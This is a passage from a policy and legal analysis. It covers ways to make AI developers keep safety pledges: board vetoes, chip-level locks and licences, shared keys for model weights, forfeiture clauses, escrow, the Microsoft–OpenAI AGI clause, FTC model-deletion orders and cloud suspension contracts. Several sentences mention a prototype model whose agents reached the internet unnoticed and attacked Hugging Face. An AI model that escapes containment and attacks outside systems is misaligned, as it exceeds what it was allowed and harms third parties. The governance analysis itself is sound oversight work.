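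A drafter can write the rules so that replacing a committee member takes longer than deciding on a release. If the review might take six months, a member with two years left in their term, whom the board can remove only for misconduct, can refuse without much fear. An outside body should fill vacancies, and an empty seat should count as a refusal, so that the company gains nothing from leaving it empty. The independent board committee that companies are to set up under the White House Accord could hold such a veto, but its terms would have to include that power.

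The strongest veto is probably a special share that carries the right to approve each release of a model above a stated capability, held by an organisation that takes no money from the developer. The developer's board could not vote to cancel that right. If managers ignored it, the organisation could sue under section 124 at once, because it would already be a stockholder. It would still need to learn of a planned release before the upload began, so the charter should require the developer to notify the organisation as well as obtain its consent.

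## Locks on computing power and model weights

Managers who ignore a veto can still train a model or publish its weights, because they control the machines and the files. A technical lock takes away part of that control by stopping the chips or keeping the weights unreadable until a fixed term ends or someone outside management approves. An attempt to train or publish before then fails as completely as Ben's deed to Carla, so a working lock is a true disabling restraint.

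Most of these locks rely on digital signatures. Someone with a private key, a secret number, can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm who signed it. Phones already use this method to install only updates the manufacturer has signed. An AI chip could use it to run only with a signed approval, or only under rules that several parties have signed.

### Rules built into the chip

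*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) sets out the most complete proposal, commissioned by the British research funding agency ARIA. Each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with its memory and a second, smaller computer called a guarantee processor. All data entering or leaving the chip would pass through the guarantee processor, which could record, encrypt or block it. If sensors detected someone opening the enclosure, the device would erase its keys and could also disable the chip permanently.

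The owner could use such a device just to prove what the chip has done. It could also load rules that the guarantee processor enforces, for example:

- a limit on the number of operations in any training run
- a ban on sending a model's weights to devices outside an approved list
- a requirement to run a large model only with a particular safeguard switched on
- a test at regular intervals during training, with no further training if the score is too high

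The last rule would make a capability trigger self-executing. It needs an automated test that gives the right answer even when a developer has trained its model to do badly on it, and nobody knows how to build such a test reliably. A limit on operations is much easier to enforce, because the guarantee processor only has to count them.

When thousands of chips work together, the same operations can be counted twice. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back with a total of 3,000. If A added that total to its own, it would record 5,000. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, avoid this by giving each chip a separate entry in a log that travels with the data. The log for a million chips would take about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the data the chips already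 exchange.

### How a developer would bind itself

Petrie and colleagues call one use of these devices a binding commitment. The developer chooses its own rule but can't remove it before an agreed date. For example, a developer with 100,000 such chips might pledge not to train any model with more than 10²⁶ operations for the next six months.

1. The developer writes the rule as a program. "No unsafe models" is too vague for a guarantee processor to check, but a limit on operations is precise enough.
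2. It loads the rule and the end date onto every device. Each device has its own clock and will not accept the rule's removal before that date.
3. Each device signs a statement of its identity, the rule and the end date. A rival or a verifier checks the signatures against a list of the devices' public keys, without seeing the developer's code or models.
4. The devices count operations as the developer trains its models, and block any step that would take a run over the limit.
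5. Some time before the end date, the developer extends the term. If it doesn't, everyone watching has a warning.

Outsiders also need to know that the developer has no other run in progress on chips without the rule. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the developer account for all its computing capacity with signed records of every job. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, 100,000 chips can perform about 6.3 × 10²⁶ in six months. A forbidden run would need about 16 percent of that, so the records could leave 3 percent unexplained without leaving room for one.

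### Making two commitments depend on each other

Anthropic's promise to delay depends partly on what its competitors do, which Anthropic judges for itself. Two developers with these devices could instead check each other's signed statements. Petrie and colleagues think it would be difficult to build in a rule that binds one company's chips only while the other's are bound, so they suggest that the two companies take turns, each binding some of its chips at a time.

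Suppose each company has 100,000 chips and binds 10,000 per turn. The first company binds a batch and sends the signed statements. The second checks them and binds a batch of its own, and the two continue taking turns. If one company stops, the other has bound at most 10,000 more chips than the company that stopped.

A gap of 10,000 chips can still matter a great deal. After eight rounds each company has 20,000 free chips, enough to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about 145 days. If the first company then binds its ninth batch and the second stops, only the second can still train the forbidden model. A short first term reduces this risk, because 20,000 chips can do only about a fifth of the forbidden run in 30 days, after which the first company's chips are free again. Once both companies have bound all their chips, they can take turns extending their terms by a month until the terms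 reach six months, and keep extending them after that. Neither is then bound for more than a month longer than the other, and a company that stops extending gives its rival about five months' warning.

Whether either side would want to leave depends on what it expects to gain. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, model this for two rival states, and the same reasoning applies roughly to companies. Let keeping the agreement be worth 1 to each side and winning the race be worth *V*. Losing the race, or a catastrophe, is worth nothing. If *c* is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and *w* is the chance that the first side to leave would otherwise win, staying is better when

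*V* × (1 − *c*) × *w* < 1

With *V* at 1.5 and *c* at 10 percent, a side should stay unless it thinks leaving first gives it more than a 74 percent chance of winning. Aarne and Petrie consider those figures reasonable for states. A company that expects to dominate a huge market might put *V* at 5, and it would then leave if it thought doing so first gave it more than a 22 percent chance of winning.

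A lock makes leaving harder, but Aarne and Petrie point out that if one side escapes its rules, the other is still bound and can't respond. Under an agreement that only lets each side check on the other, both could drop their restrictions at once, so the first to cheat would gain less. Short terms help here too. The companies could let an independent verifier release one of them after confirming that the other has escaped. They would still need legal advice, because antitrust law applies to an agreement between competitors whether a contract or a chip enforces it.

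### Licences that run out

A licence lets someone other than a chip's operator decide whether the chip can keep running at full speed. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a licence as a temporary password that unlocks a set amount of computing. When the chip has done that much work, it shuts down or slows down until its operator gets a new licence. Other licences expire on a set date.

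Petrie and colleagues regard an expiring licence as the only reliable way to switch off a chip remotely, because the chip's owner controls which messages reach it and could block a shutdown command. A chip that needs a renewed licence to keep running stops if no renewal arrives. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that a chip can check a licence without an internet connection and that someone can deliver the renewal by hand.

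The length of a licence determines how quickly a verifier can stop a run. If the verifier decides to stop it the day after renewing a 90-day licence, the chips keep running for another 89 days. In the timing condition, that wait is part of *S*. A licence measured in operations causes a similar delay. A cluster of 20,000 chips with a licence for 10²⁵ operations would run for about two weeks.

Shorter licences stop a run sooner but give the operator more renewals to manage and more chances of an accidental shutdown. Petrie and Aarne suggest delivering licences to a secure data centre over a one-way link, which lets no data out. Even a daily licence would probably not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI took more than eleven days to notice that its agents had reached the internet. Whoever issued the licences would have kept renewing them unless they had better information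 than OpenAI did.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes giving a national regulator or a treaty body the power to issue licences, and calls the result a pause button. Under a voluntary pledge, the developer could give that power to the verifier instead.

A lock could also slow a chip down instead of stopping it. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, simulated an Nvidia chip running AI models and restricted parts of its memory system. Some of these restrictions cut its speed by up to 80 percent and took full effect in well under a thousandth of a second. At the largest reduction, a one-hour task would take five hours, which gives people more time to investigate. But a slowed model can still finish a dangerous task, and Ma and Forzani leave open how to detect the danger.

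### Shared keys for model weights

A lock on the weights works even if the developer has plenty of unrestricted chips. The developer keeps the weights encrypted, and approved devices decrypt them only with signatures from several parties. Petrie and colleagues describe a version in which the weights leave one protected device only in a form that other approved devices can read. A customer could then run the model privately, with the developer's safeguards in place, without ever holding a usable copy.

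The number of signatures required matters as much as the choice of signers. If a use needs *k* signatures out of *n*, it takes *n* − *k* + 1 refusals to block it. With three signatures required out of five, the scheme still works if two keys are lost, but a verifier with one key can't block a use alone. A drafter who wants the verifier to have a veto should make its signature compulsory and also require signatures from a majority of the other signers. The verifier then needs a securely stored backup key, because losing its only key would lock everyone out.

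A lock can have separate rules for running a model and for exporting it. For example, the developer and the verifier could jointly approve internal tests, while publishing the weights would also need an outside organisation's signature. The lock has to be in place before training ends, since it can't protect a model once an unencrypted copy exists elsewhere.

Researchers have looked for ways to share control of a model without relying on secure areas of a processor. *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting* (2018) proposed giving each party a different part of the model, so that nobody could run it alone. This adds little computation but protects the model less well than computing directly on encrypted data, which was far too slow for large networks at the time. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still described shared control through secure areas of a processor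 as hypothetical.

### What each lock can stop

| | Rules on the chip | Expiring licence | Shared keys for weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Yes, when a run reaches a limit the device can measure | Yes | Only further training of a model already under the lock |
| Internal use | Yes, if the rule covers running models as well as training them | Yes | Yes, when someone tries to load the model |
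| Hosted release | Yes, for example if a required safeguard is off | Yes, on the licensed chips | Yes, when someone tries to load the model |
| Weights release | Yes, if the rule keeps weights on approved devices | No | Yes, before export |
| Speed | Before the forbidden step | When the licence runs out | At once for a new request; a model already running may continue until it needs a new approval |
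| What it cannot detect | Dangers that the rule does not describe | Any danger, unless someone tells the issuer | What people do with a model after approval |

None of these locks can establish that a permitted run is safe. For example, an operation limit that allowed GPT-5.6 Sol would probably also have allowed the prototype that attacked Hugging Face.

Petrie and colleagues also explain why a chip can't recognise misuse. A model that searches software for security flaws performs much the same computation whether someone wants to repair the flaws or exploit them. A rule could keep the model's weights inside the data centre, but the text the model produces has to leave the chip to be useful, and that text can include the commands for an attack.

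### What exists and what doesn't

By late 2026, engineers had built several parts of the lock, but the complete version was still a proposal. Some AI chips can already encrypt data while processing it and prove which software they started with. In April 2025, Nvidia's early version of this worked only within a single server. Researchers have also used existing chips to test a model without revealing the model to the tester or the questions to the developer. A prototype flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG) measures a chip's power use in detail, which helps to check what the chip is doing but doesn't restrict it.

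Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed 20 mechanisms and classed on-chip counting of operations as plausible but without a working prototype. Nvidia's H100 chip has counters that record operations, but Nvidia designed them to find faults, not to police the owner. Ansari also placed enforcement built into hardware among the least mature mechanisms. Three months later, Ma and Forzani likewise wrote that such enforcement still existed mostly in policy proposals.

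Chip tracking is closer to use. The Chip Security Act, which Congress was considering in late 2026 as part of its annual defence legislation, would require a way to check whether exported AI chips have gone to a forbidden destination. The semiconductor industry's trade association called the requirement "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster said Nvidia's staff had told him "yeah, of course we can do this".

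The Chip Security Act would do little to enforce a safety pledge, because it concerns where a chip is, not what the chip computes. The text that Rehman (2026) quotes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* applies to exported chips, so the bill would not affect an American developer's data centre at home.

### Cost and delay

Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would accept an extra 1 to 2 percent on the cost of their hardware in ordinary circumstances, 5 percent if regulations required it, and 20 percent with strong support from leadership. For a $10 billion data centre, 1 to 2 percent is $100 million to $200 million. The cost depends considerably on the design. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting the fast links between H100 chips would take about 3 percent of a chip's computing power, and encrypting all traffic to its memory would take about 11 percent, so putting the memory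 inside the enclosure is cheaper.

Delay is a bigger problem than cost. Petrie and Aarne estimate that new chips with built-in locks would replace older ones in frontier development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer starts work on them. A manufacturer that began in December 2026 would reach that point between mid-2030 and late 2034. Adding parts to existing machines might take two to four years if the parts fit easily.

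A software-only lock could come sooner. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) describes a licence that manufacturers could add by updating a chip's built-in software, possibly within a year if the chip has certain common security features. It would give less protection against someone with physical access to the chip. That weakness may be acceptable for a voluntary pledge, since a developer would have trouble hiding a large effort to break its own locks from its staff and inspectors. The developer would need the manufacturer to write and sign the update.

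### False stops

A lock that stops harmless work too often would be unusable. If each chip stopped by mistake once in ten years, a run on 20,000 chips would have five or six false stops a day. Spare chips can take over when a few stop, as they do for ordinary faults. When a lock detects a suspected breach, it should pause the work and save it instead of destroying anything. Permanently disabling a chip makes sense only as a response to physical tampering, if at all.

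Human error may do more harm. If the issuer's office forgets to renew a licence, a service that hospitals depend on could go down even though there is no safety problem. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the chip always allow a minimum set of uses, such as running approved models. But nobody could then withdraw that permission if an approved model later turned out to be dangerous.

### Who holds the key

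The political problem, according to *Resourced Authority* (2026), is that "the license signing key is the locus of governance authority." The key's holder could refuse a licence in order to punish a critic, favour a competitor or extract money, and a government could pressure the holder to do any of these.

Dividing the key among several holders helps, but the drafter has to decide whether wrongly renewing a licence is worse than wrongly refusing to renew it. If any one of three holders can renew the licence, no single holder can abuse the power to refuse, but a dangerous run stops only when all three refuse. If all three must sign, any one of them can stop the run or demand concessions from the developer. Requiring all three signatures seems better for a safety pledge that covers only the largest training runs, because a mistaken refusal delays one company's project. Letting any one holder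 renew is probably safer for a licence that controls every chip in a country.

Aarne and Petrie propose a compromise for rules that need regular updates. All the holders must approve a new rule, but a majority can extend the current one, so a single holder can't shut everything down by refusing to negotiate. Binding commitments largely avoid the problem, because the developer chooses its own rule and no outsider can add another during the term.

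### Tampering and chips outside the scheme

No enclosure is completely secure. Banks and governments already use sealed devices to protect their cryptographic keys, but an AI chip gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, which the cooling system must remove without weakening the seal. Petrie and Aarne think governments with large resources could probably defeat even the best enclosures available in 2025. Ansari argues that the goal should be to make tampering evident, as nuclear inspectors do, rather than impossible. That standard suits a company that has let inspectors and cameras into its data centres, because a broken seal has legal consequences for it.

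Chips without locks are harder to control. Tavenner, in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, equivalent to one or two of the most powerful AI supercomputers at the start of 2026. A developer that wants to escape its pledge can buy or rent ordinary chips without smuggling them. Aarne and Petrie concede that rules covering only some data centres add little beyond checking what happens there, because a developer willing to break the rules openly could move its work elsewhere.

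They see more value in a rule that ties the weights to locked devices. A developer that moved elsewhere would have to leave its best models behind and train new ones. That would take months and many chips, and others might notice. The rule doesn't prevent the developer from training new models elsewhere, so a pledge that relies on locks should also list every data centre the developer uses, including rented ones, and allow inspections.

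### What the contract has to settle

A chip can check that a signature is genuine, but not whether the signer was right to give it. If the verifier reports that a model has met the trigger and the key holder renews the licence anyway, the chips will still run. To give someone a legal right to complain, the key holder should enter a contract with the developer and the promisee that sets out when it must sign a licence and when it must refuse. The simplest rule is that the key holder must follow the verifier's written finding and has no discretion.

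The contract should also name a successor in case the key holder goes bankrupt, is bought by a competitor or loses its independence in some other way. It should set a deadline for each decision and specify what happens if the key holder misses it. A new training run should normally remain unapproved in that case. If the developer pays for wrongful refusals, a small nonprofit can hold a key without risking financial ruin each time it refuses.

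Some promises can't be built into the chip, so the developer has to agree separately to use only the listed data centres, keep the verifier informed, and extend its commitments on time. If it rents its chips, the cloud company must agree to install the lock, even if it has a contractual right to end the service. A court could order a key holder to sign or to refuse, and the contract should specify which country's courts have that power. If the key holders are in different countries, a single government will find it harder to force an approval, but a promisee may have to sue in more than one country to prevent one.

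## Forfeiture: rights that end when the pledge is broken

Chips that block forbidden jobs are still years away, but a developer could agree this month to forfeit an existing right if it breaks its pledge. The right could end automatically or at someone else's choice. It may have no connection with the forbidden act, unlike the field Ben misused and then lost, in which case losing it would not prevent the act.

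### What a developer could lose

Developers use other companies' software, data and patents under licence. If a licence ends when the developer breaks its pledge, the licensor can again refuse permission, but software already on the developer's machines keeps running. To stop that, the licensor has to sue for infringement.

Cloud service gives the other party more power because the provider controls the machines and can shut a customer out in minutes without going to court.

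A neutral party can hold money in escrow and pay it out on stated conditions. Alternatively, a surety company can issue a bond, promising to pay if the developer defaults. If it pays, it can recover the sum from the developer.

Voting control can also depend on an outside event. Delaware law lets a charter tie the votes of a class of shares to facts outside the charter, and many preferred shares gain the right to elect two directors once the company has missed six quarterly dividends. A charter could similarly move the founders' votes to a trust when a verifier certifies a breach. The company should include this clause before it issues the founders' shares. The charter terms in OpenAI's memorandum with the California Attorney General protect the nonprofit's Class N shares against changes that would "disproportionately and adversely affect" their holder, and founders with similar protection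 could refuse a forfeiture clause proposed later.

Finally, a developer could lose the model itself, by deleting it or by handing the only usable copy to a trustee.

| Right | Automatic or elected | Who receives it | Effect on the act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | Either | The licensor regains the power to refuse | Makes it costly; stops it only if a court orders that |
| Cloud service | Usually elected by the provider | The provider gets its machines back | Stops training or a hosted release until the developer finds other machines |
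| Escrow or bond | Either; close to automatic if a certificate is enough | Whoever the contract names | Makes it costly |
| Voting control | Either | A trust or other stockholders | Stops it only if the new majority gives the order in time |
| The model | Usually needs a court, a regulator or a trustee | Nobody if deleted; otherwise the trustee | Stops use of that copy |

### Whether the act needs the right

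Forfeiture halts an act only if the act needs the forfeited right, which explains most of the last column. A training run needs chips, so forfeiting the right to use them could halt it. It doesn't need the $1 billion that its developer has in escrow, so it can continue after that money is gone.

The rule has to account for substitutes. Suppose a run needs 60 more days on 50,000 chips, and a provider that supplies 30,000 of them suspends service. If the developer can move the whole run to its other 20,000 chips without losing efficiency, the run will take 150 days. The suspension delays the run by 90 days, which may be enough for a court to act, but doesn't stop it. Internal use is even harder to stop this way, because running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it. A hosted release to millions of customers is easier to stop because it constantly needs a lot of capacity.

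Another limit is that losing a software licence doesn't stop the software from running. Even if training depends on that software, forfeiture can prevent training only if someone else is able to withhold the software itself.

Voting control is a partial exception to the rule. A training run can continue without the founders' votes, but if the founders lose those votes, the new majority could order managers to stop the run. To do so, it would first have to learn of the breach, meet and agree.

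A developer needs only one copy of the weights and an internet connection to publish them, and nothing more once they are uploaded. A forfeiture triggered by the upload therefore always comes too late. The contract can solve this by tying the forfeiture to an earlier breach. For instance, if a developer loses sole control of the weights when it misses an audit, a trustee will already hold the only usable keys by the time anyone proposes to publish.

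### The Microsoft–OpenAI clause on artificial general intelligence

For almost seven years, some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on whether OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence (AGI). The clause was commercial rather than a safety pledge, since it determined which company could use and profit from AGI and would not have stopped OpenAI from building or releasing it. But it is the AI industry's best-known example of rights that end when a technical event occurs, where the parties may dispute whether it has occurred.

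When Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019, OpenAI (2019) announced that it intended to license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner. Co-founder Greg Brockman told Fortune (2019) that the company had "the option but not the obligation" to license any given technology. The contract became public during Musk's lawsuit. It defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to Techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026).

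OpenAI later explained, in a statement quoted by VentureBeat, that its nonprofit board would decide when it had attained AGI, and that Microsoft's licences "only apply to pre-AGI technology". On that wording, Microsoft would have kept its rights to older models and received none in AGI. The software developer Simon Willison, in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026), describes a more drastic effect, in which Microsoft's commercial rights would have become void. He also quotes a report that a 2023 agreement added a financial test, under which OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

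Neither definition settled the matter. Futurism, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that some Microsoft executives had always thought the clause "arbitrary and unenforceable". OpenAI executives had reportedly discussed declaring that the company had achieved AGI on the basis of a coding agent that could outperform an advanced human programmer.

In matching statements on 28 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) and Microsoft (2025) announced new terms under which an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft's licence to models and products would run through 2032 and cover models built after AGI. Verification would still end Microsoft's exclusive rights and its share of OpenAI's revenue. It would also end Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise last through 2030. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their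 own rules for AGI* pointed out that the companies had not named the panel's members or its criteria.

On 27 February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that "AGI definition and processes are unchanged" (OpenAI, 2026). On 27 April, they changed the agreement to make Microsoft's licence non-exclusive. Both companies said that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (OpenAI, 2026).

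Neither April statement mentions AGI. Willison infers from the phrase about technology progress that the clause no longer applies. The journalist Mary Jo Foley reads it the same way in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (2026), and notes that OpenAI already had deals with Amazon's and Google's cloud businesses. The inference seems right for the payments, and exclusivity has ended regardless. It is unclear from the statements what happened to the research rights.

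The definition would have been a poor trigger for a safety pledge because it doesn't specify which jobs count or whether a system outperforms people if it costs ten times as much as they do. The profit test includes a number, but it depends on a forecast of what a system could earn, and a very dangerous model might earn little.

Until October 2025 OpenAI could also make the declaration itself and benefit from it, so Microsoft had good reason to worry. A developer responsible for making the declaration under its own safety pledge has the opposite incentive. It would lose a right by declaring, so it may never do so. The expert panel would have corrected only part of this problem because its announced role was to check declarations OpenAI had already made, whereas a safety verifier needs the power to start an inquiry on its own.

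The companies could cancel the clause before it was triggered because nobody else had to agree. The incentive to cancel grows as the trigger gets closer. Suppose a forfeiture would cost the developer $50 billion and bring the holder of the right $5 billion. Both gain if the developer pays the holder any sum between those figures to cancel the clause, but the public loses its protection. A safety pledge therefore needs either a holder whose purposes forbid it to accept such a payment, such as a charity set up to enforce the pledge, or an outsider with a right under the contract that the parties may not change without the outsider's consent. American contract law allows the second arrangement if the contract is explicit about it.

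### Orders to delete a model

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, has required companies to delete models built on data they should not have used. CyberScoop calls the remedy "algorithm disgorgement". An early version, from 2019, covered algorithms derived from data that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested from Facebook.

The best-known case concerned Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever. According to the FTC, between September 2017 and August 2019 the company combined millions of faces from users' photos with public images to develop facial recognition technology, some of which it sold to other businesses. It had told users that it would not apply facial recognition unless they turned it on, and that it would delete their photos if they closed their accounts. The Federal Register's *Everalbum, Inc.; Analysis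 of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2021) describes the settlement, which covered any model that Everalbum developed even partly with users' photos.

The FTC announced the settlement in January 2021, three years and four months after the data work began, and made it final that May. The law firm Mintz (2024) reports that the company, by then called Paravision, had 90 days to delete the models and confirmed in January 2022 that it had done so. Paravision had begun to replace its technology before the settlement, releasing a newer model in September 2020 that it said used none of the Ever photos.

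The order included no fine. Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, wrote that it made Everalbum "forfeit the fruits of its deception", and contrasted it with 2019 settlements that had let Google and Facebook keep their algorithms. The forfeited model goes to nobody, unlike the field, which goes back to Ann.

Akin Gump's *FTC Orders Company to Delete Algorithms* (2022) describes the second case, in which a complaint alleged that WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, had collected children's data without their parents' consent through Kurbo, a health app for children as young as eight. This case took longer than the first. The complaint covered conduct from 2014 to 2019, and WW settled in March 2022. The settlement required WW to destroy algorithms built with the data and pay $1.5 million.

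The FTC may now be losing interest in the remedy. In March 2026, *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) quoted Commissioner Mark Meador as saying that people view such deletions as "the more extreme measures". That month the FTC settled with the dating site OkCupid, which had given nearly three million users' photos to another company in 2014. The settlement bars OkCupid and its parent, Match, from misrepresenting their privacy practices.

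Almost twelve years after receiving the photos, Clarifai deleted them anyway, along with the facial recognition models it had trained on them. Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026) reports that the FTC had not accused Clarifai of wrongdoing. Clarifai did not answer questions about how many models it had deleted or how long they had been in use.

These cases suggest that deletion works as a penalty for a company that keeps its models to itself. A deletion order can't recall published weights, because it doesn't bind the strangers who downloaded them, who may be in another country and may have renamed the file or trained the model further. Deleting the developer's own copy could make things worse, because its safety staff could no longer study a model that criminals still had. A deletion clause should therefore let a trustee keep a sealed copy for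 research.

After deleting a model, the developer still has the staff, code and data it could use to train another. If the pledge restricts that kind of model and not only one copy, it has to forbid retraining as well.

### Money set aside in advance

Escrow can't stop a run, but it deters better than a claim for damages because the claimant doesn't have to find the money years later. In the earlier example, the developer stood to gain $500 million, with a 60 percent chance of being caught and a 50 percent chance of then having to pay, so the sum at risk had to exceed $1.67 billion to deter it. If escrow raises the chance of payment to 95 percent, about $880 million is enough. If that money earns 4 percent in escrow but would earn 10 percent in the business, escrow costs the developer about $53 million a year.

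A letter of credit is probably the fastest way to pay. A bank promises to pay a named recipient when the bank receives a specified document, such as the verifier's certificate of breach. The bank checks the document, not whether the verifier was right, and courts rarely block payment except for serious fraud. Because the bank pays with its own money, the developer's bankruptcy normally doesn't prevent payment. The verifier should not be the recipient, because it would then profit from finding a breach.

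The rule against penalties also applies to money that a party has already handed over. In *Kuish v. Smith* (2010), a buyer put down $620,000 in "non-refundable" deposits on a $14 million house in California and then backed out. The sellers found another buyer at $15 million, so the breach cost them little or nothing. A California appeals court made them return the deposits. A developer could likewise sue to recover its escrow money if the promisee's loss was small.

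A legislature can avoid much of this difficulty by requiring a bond. Since 1977, American coal companies have had to post one before opening a surface mine, and regulators use it to restore the land if a company doesn't. They base its size on the likely cost of restoration. No comparable estimate exists for an unsafe model, so lawmakers would have to choose a figure.

### How courts limit forfeiture

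Courts dislike forfeiture because the loss can far exceed the harm, so they usually read an ambiguous clause as a promise. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a licence let anyone copy some free model-train software "provided that" they credited its authors. A federal appeals court held that this was a condition of the licence, so a company that left out the credits could be infringing copyright and might face an injunction. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), another federal appeals court read an online game's rule against automated software as only a promise, so breaking it did not make players' use of the game infringing. A pledge should therefore state that the right ends if a specified event occurs, because "the developer shall not" may create only a promise.

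Even when a forfeiture clause is clear, the holder can lose the right to enforce it by ignoring a breach. A landlord who knows that a tenant has broken the lease but keeps accepting rent may waive the right to evict for that breach. A cloud provider that keeps sending invoices after a certificate of breach runs the same risk. The contract can state that accepting payment waives nothing, but a provider that overlooks breaches for long enough may waive that term too. It is safer to let only the promisee waive a breach, and only in writing.

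Courts can also excuse a forfeiture to prevent injustice. California's Civil Code allows this if the party at fault fully compensates the other side, unless the breach was grossly negligent, wilful or fraudulent. A developer that delivered an audit report two days late might get relief, but one that knowingly released a forbidden model should not.

Bankruptcy can also make forfeiture harder to enforce. Once an American company files for bankruptcy, others generally need the court's permission to end its contracts or take its property. Courts also disregard most clauses that end a contract because of the bankruptcy itself. A clause triggered by a safety breach is more likely to be enforced, but the company may be able to keep the contract by fixing the breach.

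Wording that ends a right automatically doesn't always work. NextWave, a telephone company, bid about $4.7 billion for radio licences that were to cancel automatically if it missed a payment. When it went bankrupt and stopped paying, the Federal Communications Commission declared the licences cancelled and auctioned them again. In 2003 the U.S. Supreme Court held the cancellation unlawful, because a government agency may not revoke a bankrupt company's licence solely for not paying a debt that bankruptcy can wipe out. That rule would not protect a developer that lost a licence for running a dangerous model, and bankruptcy law generally lets governments keep enforcing safety rules. A private promisee has no such exemption, so it should act before the developer files for bankruptcy.

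### A cloud contract that suspends service

Access to computing power is the most promising right to put at risk, since training and hosted release both need it and the provider can withdraw it immediately. A suspension clause between a developer, its cloud provider and a promisee could work as follows.

1. The verifier finds that the developer has started a training run without a required audit. It signs a certificate that identifies the run and the breach.
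2. It sends the certificate to all three parties. The provider checks only that the signature is genuine.
3. Within four hours, the provider saves the run, stops it and blocks any transfer of the weights out of the developer's account. Services that customers already use continue unless the certificate names them.
4. The developer may dispute the certificate before an arbitrator, who has to rule within seven days. The run stays stopped in the meantime.
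5. Service resumes when the verifier certifies that the developer has corrected the breach, or when the arbitrator overturns the certificate.

The clause suspends the contract instead of ending it, partly so that a developer cannot escape a purchase it regrets by breaking its safety pledge. Such purchases can be large. In October 2025, for example, OpenAI agreed to buy a further $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft.

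Amazon's suspension of Parler, a social network, is a precedent for such a quick stop. On 9 January 2021 Amazon's cloud business told Parler that it would suspend service the next day because Parler had failed to remove threats of violence. Parler sued on 11 January. On 21 January a federal judge refused to order Amazon to restore the service, and found that the contract probably allowed immediate suspension.

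Amazon could afford to lose Parler, but the biggest developers are much more valuable customers. Prior's *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* (2026) reports that Microsoft received that sum in the year to June 2026, when OpenAI still owed it $6 billion. 24matins' *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (2026) puts the figure for a single quarter at $10 billion, nearly 11 percent of Microsoft's revenue. At that rate a 30-day interruption would put about $3.3 billion at risk, though part of the revenue is a share of OpenAI's sales rather than payment for computing. Foley reports that OpenAI accounted for 45 percent of Microsoft's $625 billion backlog of cloud orders, or about $281 billion. Microsoft also owned roughly 27 percent of OpenAI after the restructuring, so an interruption would hurt it as a stockholder too.

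A provider in that position is unlikely to suspend service voluntarily. The contract should oblige it to suspend, and let the promisee sue if it doesn't. The developer should also keep paying for its reserved machines during the suspension, so that the provider loses no rent by complying. The provider would still have some incentive not to suspend, since it may fear losing the customer when the contract ends. If the provider is also a large investor in the developer, a chip-level lock with an independent key holder would be more reliable.

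Because the developer keeps paying during a suspension, a mistaken one is expensive. If the reserved machines cost $15 million a day, a developer that wins before the arbitrator after seven days has paid $105 million for idle chips and lost a week to its rivals. It will reasonably want compensation. But if the provider had to pay, it would examine every certificate before acting, and a small verifier might never issue one if it were liable. The contract should protect the provider whenever it acts on a genuine certificate, make the verifier liable only for bad faith, and set up an insurance policy or fund to cover honest mistakes. Saving the run before stopping it also reduces the loss.

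The most serious weakness is that the developer can move to another provider. Parler was back online with another company after about five weeks. A frontier developer needs far more specialised machines, but it may already have access to them through other providers. HotHardware's *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* lists a $38 billion agreement between OpenAI and Amazon's cloud business and a reported $300 billion arrangement with Oracle. If Microsoft alone suspended service, it would slow OpenAI but not stop it.

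The model itself can be moved quickly, since ten terabytes of saved training data would cross a 100-gigabit link in about 13 minutes. The provider therefore has to block transfers before the developer learns of the certificate, and the developer must not keep a usable backup elsewhere. The clause fails if the developer gets early warning. When Microsoft withdrew some services from an Israeli military intelligence unit in September 2025, The Guardian reported that the unit had moved its data out of Microsoft's Dutch data centre in early August, within days of the newspaper's first article.

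The developer can close most of this gap by signing the same clause with every provider it uses, so that one certificate suspends service from all of them. The contracts should be separate, because cloud companies that agreed among themselves to refuse a customer could face an antitrust claim for an illegal boycott. The developer also has to promise to rent only from providers that have signed, and to put its own data centres under a similar control. If it secretly rents chips elsewhere, the clause doesn't cover them, and the promisee has to discover this and ask a court for an injunction.

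## One pledge drafted under each form

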